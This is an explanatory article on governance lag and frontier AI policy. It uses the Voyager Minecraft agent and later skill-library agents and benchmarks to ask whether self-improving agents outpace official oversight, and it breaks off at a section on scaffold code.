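# Can policymakers keep pace with frontier AI when agents such as Voyager improve themselves?

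## What does it mean for policy to keep pace with AI?

Governance lag is the delay between a change in a technology and an adequate official response. Legal scholars also call it the pacing problem. The idea is about a century old, and people have used it to think about forests, air pollution and nuclear power. Writers on AI policy now apply it to the most capable AI systems and the governments trying to regulate them.

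Some AI systems keep improving after release without being retrained. Voyager, a program from 2023, taught itself to play the video game Minecraft by saving code that worked and reusing it. The results of an official test of such a system may soon be out of date.

### The parts of an AI system

These systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text and computer code by training on enormous amounts of text. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each part of the model's network affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. After release, the weights normally don't change until the developer trains the model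 again.

The *base model* is the trained language model inside a larger system, before anyone adds tools, memory or other software. (The Safety Report keeps the term for the product of the first training stage alone, but people who build agents often use it in the wider sense.)

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, reading the result and acting again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do with little or no human oversight. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the usual contents of a scaffold: a fixed text that frames the task, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that turns the model's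 reply into a usable answer. Many scaffolds also include a memory.

Two systems with identical weights can differ a good deal in what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates models from systems for this reason. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. The report adds that when AI systems have discovered more efficient algorithms, the advances often depended more on how engineers had put the system together than on the newest model.

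*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, though some definitions leave out the systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) explicitly includes agents, groups of agents and robots that run on frontier models. If an agent stores a thousand new skills while its model stays the same, the frontier AI that regulators care about has changed only under a definition that includes agents.

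### Where the idea of governance lag comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn first stated the idea in full in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (Ogburn, 1922). He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to it. He argued that material conditions tend to change first and the adjustment follows after a delay, sometimes of many years. In his simplest example, cutting American forests freely made sense while trees were plentiful and people few. By about 1875 it no longer did, but conservation did not become a serious movement until after 1904, so Ogburn put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

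Ogburn also admitted that both ends of a lag are hard to date, and they still are. Dating the beginning requires a judgment about when somebody should have acted. The end is uncertain because a new policy may take hold only in part. When he wrote, many private owners were still cutting forests in the old way, and he granted that one could argue the country had not yet fully adopted conservation. He allowed that a society might adapt before the material change arrived, but thought this would take a great deal of planning and prediction.

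The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology's effects show up only once people have deployed it widely and arranged their lives and businesses around it, which gives them an interest in keeping it as it is. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases of this dilemma, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

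Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, which people who cite him often leave out. As Genus and Stirling show, he recommended keeping several technical options open, favoring decisions that can be corrected later, and building systems that tolerate mistakes.

AI policy faces a version of this dilemma, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts more weight on the danger of waiting. It argues from the history of internet governance that early choices shape what comes later and that the opportunity to set up good rules may not last.

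Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislatures worked quickly. The pacing problem concerns speed, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as compounding the dilemma. The term is most closely associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his own chapter, Marchant claims that fields such as computing and DNA sequencing have been growing exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

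He also has a complaint unrelated to speed, which is that too many statutes are written as if the world won't change. Congress, for instance, based its requirements for meeting the national ozone standard on the standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. After an update, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. The drafters could have foreseen this change, since it didn't involve a surprise invention.

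*The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) applies the term "pacing problem" to the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not define general-purpose AI, and in the last weeks of talks negotiators were still arguing over how to cover the most capable models.

However, Karanai Margan points out in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators often wait on purpose, because many new technologies fail and early rules for them would be wasted or badly aimed. He uses the term "pacing problem" only for a lag that has become unreasonable. That seems the right use, but it means that the length of a lag isn't enough to show that anything has gone wrong.

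### Three kinds of lag, and when a lag ends

A more exact account comes from the engineer Shaoshan Liu, who writes about robots and their effect on jobs. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, defines the lag as both a delay and a mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in the use of the technology and an institutional response able to address the consequences. He divides it into three:

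- Observational lag is the time it takes for a deployment and its effects to become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag is the time it takes for help to reach the workers or regions that lose out.

Liu counts a policy response as "substantive" only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded program of adjustment, or delivers material support. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not end the measured response time. This strict test is useful in AI policy, where announcements are common. But it is also a little generous, since opening a review counts even if the review runs for a year and changes nothing.

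Liu warns against judging policy by response time alone. A government may respond quickly to every deployment it knows about and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of deployments or leave out important details. His example of poor visibility is a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people still pick and pack. Employment statistics show the same workers in the same jobs, although their work has changed.

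He writes about robots and acknowledges that data on robots running general AI models are limited. But observational and institutional lag also apply fairly well to self-improving agents. An agent that has accumulated new skills may keep the same name and weights, much as the warehouse worker keeps the same job title. Distributive lag is less relevant to whether the rules for frontier AI are up to date, because it concerns wages, retraining and regional decline.

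### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

People who say that policy cannot keep pace with AI may have quite different failures in mind.

People who say policy cannot keep pace with AI may mean that governments cannot pass laws as fast as companies release models. This is true but not very interesting, because rules have nearly always trailed inventions, as Karanai Margan observes, and a legislature would need a new law for each model only if its laws described models individually. A parliament that legislated that fast would also face the evidence dilemma.

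People who say policy cannot keep pace with AI may mean that governments cannot notice a change in time to act on it. How much time they have depends on the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then began to clean them up. The article counts this as a success, provided that the environment avoided sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Late notice is tolerable when harm builds slowly and people can undo it, but much worse when harm is sudden or permanent.

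Or they may mean that the rules themselves stop working once the technology changes. The ozone requirements would fail this way. A rule that sets a result and lets the company choose the method is more likely to last, because a new method does not make it obsolete. But Karanai Margan notes that companies may aim for the specified result and neglect the underlying problem.

These failures can occur separately. A country could pass an AI law every month and still have no way to learn that an agent had changed since its last test. Another country could have one old statute, broad enough to cover whatever agents learn to do, and an agency that detects changes early. The second country would look slow if judged by its number of new laws, but it would be better prepared for an agent like Voyager.

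### The argument that policymakers will fall behind

The case from self-improving agents is about noticing and about rules that last, more than about the number of laws. It runs in four steps:

1. Agents can gain abilities after release, without retraining and without a human directing the process.
2. Such gains can outrun official notice, or escape it altogether.
3. Rules tied to a system as it was when somebody tested it then go out of date.
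4. Policymakers therefore fall behind, unless the rules change form or development slows down.

Different writers defend different steps. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, comes closest to holding the first three together. The paper cites Voyager as a demonstration of lasting memory and accumulating skill, alongside Reflexion, an agent that improves through written feedback on its own attempts. Tallam claims more generally that modern agents increasingly change the conditions that shape their next outputs, through memory and files they can edit, and that some may in time adjust their own weights.

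For step 2 Tallam offers a formal version. An agent has five layers that can change: its original training, its later training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights after that. The total drift between two dates is

$$D(t_0,t_1)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\alpha_\ell\, d_\ell$$

where $d_\ell$ is how far layer $\ell$ has moved and $\alpha_\ell$ is how much that layer matters for safety. Overseers see only a part of this, $D_{\mathrm{obs}}$, through logs, visible files and behavior. The governance problem appears when $D$ grows materially faster than $D_{\mathrm{obs}}$.

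Memory is a hard layer to govern in an agent that stores what it learns, because an inspector can read the contents and still not know how strongly they will shape later decisions. Tallam scores each layer for how hard it is to govern, using illustrative values rather than measurements. The score rises with how often the layer changes and how much it affects later behavior, and falls with how easily people can see and reverse the changes. Memory gets 0.61. The agent's self-description changes more often but gets only 0.02, because people can read and undo edits to it.

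*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for a broader form of step 2, that AI capabilities evolve faster than the evidence about their risks and limits. This claim is about frontier AI in general and does not depend on agents improving themselves.

The idea in step 3 is older than modern AI. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland wrote that regulations on information technology "often address a snapshot of a technology" that is already changing. Karanai Margan argues that AI changes so quickly that rules can be irrelevant by the time they take effect. Tallam applies the point to individual agents, asking whether an agent stays within the assumptions under which somebody authorized it. Tallam fears that many small updates, each of them reasonable, could add up to behavior that nobody approved.

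*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a related weakness, which is that regulators rely mostly on companies to find and control risks in their own systems. Because agents cannot reliably explain what they do, companies have trouble correcting them, and oversight may become a formality.

The two exits in step 4 roughly match two options Emborg set out in Verfassungsblog: speed up oversight, or slow down the development and release of the technology. Emborg considered them compatible and focused on faster oversight, which was less controversial and more clearly within European lawmakers' power. One proposal was to let the European Commission revise the list of high-risk uses without a full new law. Marchant's remedies include changes to the rules themselves, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of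 detailed instructions.

The word "unless" in step 4 therefore matters a great deal. If a rule applied to whatever an agent can currently do, and somebody had the duty and the means to keep checking, the rule would not go out of date even if the agent kept learning, as in step 1.

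## How did Voyager teach itself to play Minecraft?

Voyager plays Minecraft by using GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023, to choose tasks and write programs that carry them out. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) described it as the first agent run by a language model to keep learning in Minecraft without human help. The researchers, who worked at NVIDIA and four American universities, interacted with GPT-4 only by sending it text and reading its replies, and never retrained it. Voyager stored what it learned as programs in a growing *skill library*.

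### Minecraft and its tools

Each new game of Minecraft puts the player in a large, newly generated world of blocks. Players can dig up blocks and put them down elsewhere, make tools, grow food, fight monsters or build a castle. The game has no set goal or storyline, which makes it useful for studying what an agent does when nobody gives it a list of tasks.

Progress is still fairly easy to measure, because tools come in a sequence. A player breaks up a tree by hand and makes a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Each level takes several steps. To get from stone to iron, for example, the player must build a furnace out of stone, find ore and smelt it into ingots.

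The game continues past diamonds. A benchmark in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) has ten milestones from collecting the first log to getting a diamond, and fourteen more up to defeating the Ender Dragon, the closest thing Minecraft has to a final opponent. Those later milestones take the player through the Nether, a dangerous second world reached through a portal.

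### The learning loop

Voyager repeats one cycle for as long as it runs. It starts by sending GPT-4 a prompt (a text containing instructions and information) to get the next task. Wang and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the aim was to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and that the next task should be new but not too hard. The prompt also contains the agent's current state, including its possessions, position and the blocks around it, and a record of its completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5, a much cheaper model, adds background by generating and answering questions about the game.

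At first, the researchers included little more in GPT-4's prompt than basic materials, equipment, position and surroundings. They added health, hunger and the time of day only after Voyager had completed fifteen tasks. They also excluded building tasks because Voyager received text but no pictures, so it had no good way to check whether a house looked right.

Once it has a task, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program to carry it out. The program controls the character through Mineflayer, an open-source library for making Minecraft bots. To make this easier, the researchers wrote functions on top of Mineflayer that GPT-4 can use in its programs, such as one that finds and mines a given number of blocks and another that attacks a monster and collects what it drops.

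Voyager then runs the program and gets two kinds of feedback. Messages from the game show what is missing, such as seven more ingots for an iron chestplate. Error messages from the JavaScript interpreter show what is wrong with the code. In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After getting the error message, it made a wooden axe from acacia planks.

A second GPT-4 prompt serves as a critic. It gives GPT-4 the task and the agent's state after the attempt, and GPT-4 replies with whether the agent succeeded and, if it failed, some advice. The verdict usually depends on what the agent is carrying. Rotten flesh, for example, counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. With this critic, the researchers didn't have to program a separate test for every task GPT-4 might propose.

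If an attempt fails, GPT-4 tries again with the old code, the feedback, the errors and the critic's advice in its prompt. After four failed rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on to a different one. It may retry the failed task later.

If the attempt succeeded, Voyager saves the program in a library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of what the program does, and another model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so Voyager can find a relevant program even if the wording differs. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager compares the embedding of that suggestion and the latest feedback with those in the library, then adds the five closest programs to GPT-4's prompt. In 309 test cases, the right program was among the five 96.5% of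 the time.

### One skill, from proposal to reuse

Together, the worked examples in the paper's prompts and code show how Voyager can add a skill called `craftWoodenPickaxe` to its library and use it in later skills.

Suppose the agent has collected some wood and GPT-4 proposes making a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 writes a program, but after the program runs, the agent has only a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. The critic's feedback is that the agent has enough materials and should use three planks and two sticks at the crafting table. GPT-4 corrects the program, the pickaxe appears in the inventory, and the critic accepts the result. Voyager then writes a description of the program and stores it.

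Later, the task is to mine cobblestone, which players get by mining stone. The search brings up the pickaxe program, and GPT-4 writes `mineCobblestone`, which first checks whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe. If it doesn't, `mineCobblestone` runs `craftWoodenPickaxe`, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out again how to make one. `mineCobblestone` then looks for stone and mines eight blocks.

Later skills can build on earlier ones. For example, the program for smelting iron, `smeltFiveRawIron`, calls another skill, `craftFurnace`, if the agent has no furnace.

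The researchers asked GPT-4 to write generic, reusable programs, but some of the programs it wrote are quite narrow. `mineCobblestone` always mines eight blocks and `smeltFiveRawIron` always smelts five pieces of iron, whatever the task needs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who developed a more recent Minecraft agent, tell their agents in *OpenKAGE* not to store such programs as skills, because a skill should still work when the amounts change.

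### How well it played

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, each for 160 prompting iterations. An iteration is roughly one round of writing and running code. Voyager found about 63 different items per run (63, 58 and 67, according to the published lists). The researchers compared it with three other ways of using GPT-4. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflection on past attempts, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones.

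Of the three baseline agents, AutoGPT found the most items, with 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs. Reflexion found five in each run, and ReAct found no more than four. Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT. It also traveled 2.3 times as far as the baselines, which often stayed in one area.

The three agents compared with Voyager were fairly weak baselines. Their creators had designed them for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them because no language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification. None had a skill library or a source of suitable tasks. They all received the same broad instruction to explore and collect as many items as possible.

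Wang and colleagues also report that Voyager reached the wooden tool level 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, in an average of 6 iterations rather than 92. It reached the stone level 8.5 times faster and the iron level 6.4 times faster.

AutoGPT's 92 came with a spread of 72, so its three runs must have differed enormously. In one of its exploration runs it collected eleven kinds of item and not a single tool. If these were the same runs, one very slow run probably pulled up the average. Runs of about 50, 50 and 175 iterations would produce both the 92 and the 72, and Voyager would then be about eight times faster than AutoGPT on a normal run. (A run of 175 would exceed the stated limit of 160. But if the spreads are standard deviations, at least one of AutoGPT's runs to iron tools must have exceeded it too, since three runs within the limit cannot average 135 with a spread of 103.)

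The skill library contributed almost nothing to Voyager's 15.3-fold speedup over earlier agents in making wooden tools. Without the library, Voyager needed 7 iterations to make a wooden tool, and it reached stone tools slightly sooner than the full version did. The library mattered more for iron tools, which took 21 iterations with it and 29 without.

Only one of Voyager's three runs produced a diamond tool, after 102 iterations. No run without the skill library did, and neither did any run of the other agents. With only three attempts each, one success against none is weak evidence of a real difference.

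### The test in a new world

Wang and colleagues then ran a better test of the library. They emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it had not done before. Voyager made three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt. GPT-4 split each task into smaller goals. The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in parentheses.

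| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

The library made Voyager faster at every task, and nearly twice as fast at the diamond pickaxe. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, so what it had learned in the first world mostly saved time on tasks it could already do.

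AutoGPT gained more, failing all 12 attempts on its own but succeeding in 4 with Voyager's library. As *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) puts it, such a library "can outlive the agent that built it". AutoGPT's improvement may be the most important result in the Voyager paper for anyone tracking what agents can do, because copying a skill file is far easier than training a model.

Being asked for a specific tool also seems to have helped. Without its library, Voyager never made a diamond tool in 160 iterations of free exploration, but it made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts when asked for one.

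### Which parts did the work

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found.

Changing how tasks were chosen caused the largest drop. When Voyager received random tasks, drawn from 101 items it had obtained before, it found 93% fewer items. This is a harsh comparison, since a random task may call for materials many steps away. It shows that order matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 is especially good at choosing tasks. The researchers also tried a fixed list of ten tasks leading from wood to a diamond. It did worse than GPT-4's choices, but the list was aimed at one diamond, while the score rewarded variety.

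Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%. Without it, Voyager wrote and revised code for a set number of rounds and had no good way to tell when to move on. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognize that having string meant the agent had beaten a spider.

The choice of model mattered about as much. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 chose the tasks and judged the results in both versions, so this figure reflects only its advantage in programming. Wang and colleagues thought Voyager needed GPT-4's better code to work, even though GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5.

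Without the skill library, Voyager did well early on and then tended to level off. This fits the tool results, where the library made little difference until the agent reached iron tools. A wooden pickaxe is easy to work out from scratch, but by the time the agent needs iron, having the earlier steps ready saves a lot of effort.

Most of Voyager's performance therefore came from GPT-4 and the loop that the researchers built around it. The library added a smaller gain, which grew as tasks got harder. It was the only one of these parts that the agent built up by playing.

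### In what sense did Voyager improve itself?

A *self-improving agent* gets better at later tasks through its own activity. Voyager meets this definition, and the best evidence is the test in the new world. Voyager wrote its stored programs and chose its practice tasks itself.

Only Voyager's skill library improved. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how agents change after their first training, describes Voyager as a "frozen GPT-4 agent" with a growing collection of skills. Retraining a model to learn new things can make it lose old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Voyager avoids this by adding new programs without changing the old ones. Because GPT-4 itself did not change, testing it alone would have given the same result before and after Voyager's run.

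Voyager's way of learning never changed either. It used the same prompts, the same critic and the same limit of four rounds throughout. It gained more programs to work with but did not become a better learner. This is far from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. Wang and colleagues write that combining skills "compounds the agent's abilities rapidly", but three runs of 160 iterations can't show whether the growth would continue.

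"Taught itself" also slightly overstates what Voyager did, since it started with GPT-4's extensive knowledge of Minecraft. The researchers could supply pages from a Minecraft wiki, but they considered this optional because even GPT-3.5 had a good knowledge of the game. Voyager had to turn existing knowledge, such as how to smelt iron ore in a furnace, into working code. This is a real achievement, but a different one from learning an unfamiliar game.

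GPT-4's knowledge had gaps. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. It also tried to burn cobblestone as fuel, and called functions that nobody had written. (The copper sword has since become possible. Mojang (2025), the company behind Minecraft, announced copper tools, and according to PC Gamer's *After four long years, Mojang is finally making copper useful in Minecraft*, copper weapons and armor were part of the same update.)

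Voyager also had help controlling the character. It never had to interpret an image or press a key. Mineflayer handled movement, and the researchers' functions combined whole activities, such as finding, reaching and mining a block, into one command. The agent also kept its possessions when it died. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this help, which is why they didn't compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen.

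Yuan and colleagues give some idea of how much the hand-written functions mattered. They rebuilt Voyager with a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, keeping its main parts but removing those functions. They ran 30 copies for 30 days of game time on hard difficulty, and only one made diamond tools. On average each copy died 229 times, and 88% of the deaths repeated an earlier one, with the same cause in nearly the same place.

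The same model did far better without lasting memory or a skill library, as long as it could set its own goals and see the result of each short program before writing the next. In this setup, 16 of 30 agents made diamond tools, and they died an average of 28 times each.

The test by Yuan and colleagues does not show that the original results were mistaken. They say that it does not cover the original system, and that Voyager's fixed first task could fail repeatedly without the functions. The two versions also differed in more than memory. Still, the test results suggest that Voyager relied heavily on prepared commands, and that its loop may even hinder a newer model.

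### Minecraft agents since Voyager

Smyth and Suglia (2025) built directly on Voyager in *VoyagerVision*, giving it screenshots and a newer model, GPT-4o, so that it could attempt buildings. In 12 runs of 50 iterations each, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures, most of them simple. In a separate test with five set structures, it succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts. It built seven of ten poles, but only two of ten walls and one of ten Nether portals. The critic accepted four pyramids, but two of them were wrong.

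Smyth and Suglia also found that replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o made Voyager slower. A wooden pickaxe took 11 iterations instead of 6, and one of three runs never reached an iron pickaxe within the limit of 30. They suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 particularly well. A newer model does not automatically improve an agent if the software around it stays the same.

Other developers have kept the skill library but changed where the skills come from. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, an agent called Odyssey starts with 223 skills that its developers wrote or carried over, some of them from Voyager. Without these, the small model behind Odyssey mostly fails to write code that runs. Developers have also used skill libraries for robots and ordinary computer work.

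Yuan and colleagues built OpenKAGE, a system that lets agents learn from each other. Three agents play in separate worlds but share the programs they write, along with written lessons such as what to do before entering a dark cave. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and without the functions that Voyager had, 24 of 30 agents made diamond tools and 4 entered the Nether. Only one of 30 reached the Nether when the agents could not share. When an agent used a skill, another agent had written it more than 60% of the time.

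Yuan and colleagues then gave one group's skills and lessons to a new group of agents running on a different, weaker model. Seven of these nine agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started with nothing. This was a small test in a single Minecraft world, but the result is consistent with AutoGPT's gains from Voyager's library in 2023.

By October 2026, agents could finish the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent from Google DeepMind into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents used Mineflayer, as Voyager did, but received no skill library, no sequence of tasks and no functions written for the game. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The model use up to that point cost about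 $520 at introductory list prices.

This result came from a single run on the Easy setting, and the model, like GPT-4, started with extensive knowledge of Minecraft. Mineflayer also gave the agents information that a human player cannot see, such as the location of blocks hidden behind rock. The result is still a large advance on one diamond tool in three runs.

The Gemini agents also built up a collection of reusable code without a purpose-made skill library. They had general instructions to make their own tools and keep notes in a shared memory, but no instructions on what to make or record. They wrote 42 helper functions. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a problem with Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. All four agents used a helper function with the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

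## Have later agents improved themselves outside games?

Yes, agents have made themselves better at programming, spreadsheet work and even AI research, though in different ways. An agent may add to its stored skills, as Voyager did, or rewrite its scaffold, the code around the model. A model may set its own training tasks, and training on them changes its weights. AI systems may also help their developers build the next model, which then replaces the older systems.

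Later agents that store skills have had mixed results. Helping to build the next model matters most for the speed of AI progress, and Voyager has very little to do with that work.

### Stored skills

Many agents now share a skill format that came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Each skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, and sometimes scripts or reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills online, possibly with some overlap between sources. In a large sample, about 60% contained only the instructions file, whereas every skill in Voyager's library was a program.

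Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 87 professional tasks to measure whether skills help. In one task the agent identifies places at risk of flooding from river data, and in another it analyzes the official filings of hedge funds. All but six of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour, and a program checks each result. There are three conditions:

- Without skills, the agent receives only the task.
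- With human-written skills, it can also read instructions that people prepared for that class of task.
- With self-written skills, the agent first reads the task and writes skills for it, but has orders not to solve it. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills to help.

Li and colleagues found that human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, and every combination improved. They also tested skills the agents wrote themselves on three of the combinations, and all three did worse than with no skills.

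| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

(An earlier version of the study found an average loss of only 1.3 points. That figure still appears in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues.)

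To find out why, Li and colleagues read the records of twelve attempts, chosen because the conditions gave very different results. In ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In another case, writing the skills used up the attempt before the agent had delivered anything. One skill wrongly insisted that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent's answer came out wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimeter reading as well, so even this error is debatable.)

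These explanations don't fully account for the losses. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, not lower it by 11 points. Missing trials could explain at most about three points. Twelve extreme cases also can't show how common each problem is.

More importantly, the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Voyager saved a program only after it had worked. In these three set-ups, models could not write themselves useful advice from what they already knew, but the experiment did not test whether they could learn from experience.

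The 16.6-point gain from human-written skills probably also overstates what a typical skill adds to a typical task, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that some of the skills nearly spell out the solution.

The test became more realistic in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of tasks when it had to load the human-written skills, and 51.2% when it could choose which to load. When it had to find them in a collection of 34,000 skills, it passed 40.1%. With the human-written skills removed from the collection, it passed 38.4%, barely more than the 35.4% it passed with no skills. Two weaker models did slightly worse with this reduced collection than with no skills.

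Voyager's search nearly always found the right program, but its library was small and covered a single game. The best search method that Liu, Ji and colleagues tried found 65.5% of the relevant skills in its top five results. The measures aren't identical, but searching a large and varied library is clearly harder.

### Does a self-written skill need a reliable check?

One explanation for Voyager's success is that in Minecraft it is easy to check whether a program worked. Results are seldom as clear in ordinary work, so an agent may store bad advice without finding out. If this explanation is right, self-written skills should start to help once an agent can test them.

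*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes skills while working on tasks. If a skill includes code with tests, it must pass them before the agent can store it, and a skill that fails goes back for repair. The agent checks written instructions in weaker ways, such as trying them out in an isolated environment. It also keeps notes on how each skill performed.

On 75 SkillsBench tasks, MUSE-Autoskill passed 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had written and 59.67% with human-written ones. The skills it wrote, tested and repaired therefore gave about half the benefit of human-written ones. They also worked in another agent, Hermes, which passed 51.90% of tasks with them and 48.02% with human-written skills. AutoGPT had similarly benefited from Voyager's library.

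Lin and colleagues also report small gains from self-written skills in Codex running GPT-5.5, the same combination that lost 11 points in the SkillsBench test. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on how the agent writes its skills and how it receives them later.

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the explanation. Its system looks up public documentation, writes skills from it, and then builds its own tests from facts it can verify independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It revises the skills up to three times without seeing the benchmark's tests. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 25.5% to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% it reached using human-written skills. GPT-5.2's score rose from 25.0% to 42.1%.

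Skills written in a single pass, without research or tests, lowered Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points but raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2, so testing isn't always necessary. The full system also had access to outside knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the value of the tests from that of the research. In manufacturing, neither model passed any task with the system's skills, although Opus 4.6 reached 46.7% with human-written ones.

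Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SKILLAXE*, managed without any tests. SkillAxe runs an agent on the same task with and without a skill, and a language model compares the results. It looks for four kinds of problem:

- The skill may make the result worse.
- The agent may use it for the wrong tasks.
- The agent may ignore its instructions, or the instructions may be too vague to follow.
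- The skill may cover only one of several reasonable ways to do the task.

SkillAxe then rewrites the skill to fix the problems it found. It tries to leave good instructions alone when the agent was at fault. For example, it doesn't change an instruction that gives the exact code for a shade of yellow just because the agent used another shade, but it adds the code if the skill only asks for "yellow".

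On SkillsBench, one round of diagnosis and repair raised the pass rate with self-written skills from 32.5% to 41.6%, closing 47% to 67% of the gap to human-written skills, depending on the scoring method. Almost all of the gain came from finishing more often. The share of tasks with a gradable result rose from 49.4% to 72.7%, while those results were about as likely to be correct as before. A language model comparing two attempts can easily detect a missing file but has more trouble detecting a wrong number, which seems to have limited how much the skills improved.

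Gautam and colleagues also let Excel Copilot, Microsoft's spreadsheet agent, build a library of 22 skills from its past attempts at 200 tasks. With these skills, it passed 26 of 50 new tasks (52%), up from 8 (16%), which is a large gain, though on a small sample. Many of its earlier failures came from not knowing how to operate the program, such as writing formulas without making Excel recalculate them. This is the closest parallel to Voyager in office work, since the agent learned from its own attempts and reused the lessons on new tasks.

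A weaker version of the explanation therefore holds. Agents can benefit from skills they have never tested properly, especially if they used to fail in obvious ways. To get more answers right, they probably need a check that separates right answers from plausible but wrong ones.

### Scaffold code

An agent's work can be checked almost as easily in programming as in Minecraft, because a computer can run the code and test it. An agent's scaffold is code, so a programming agent can work on its own scaffold.

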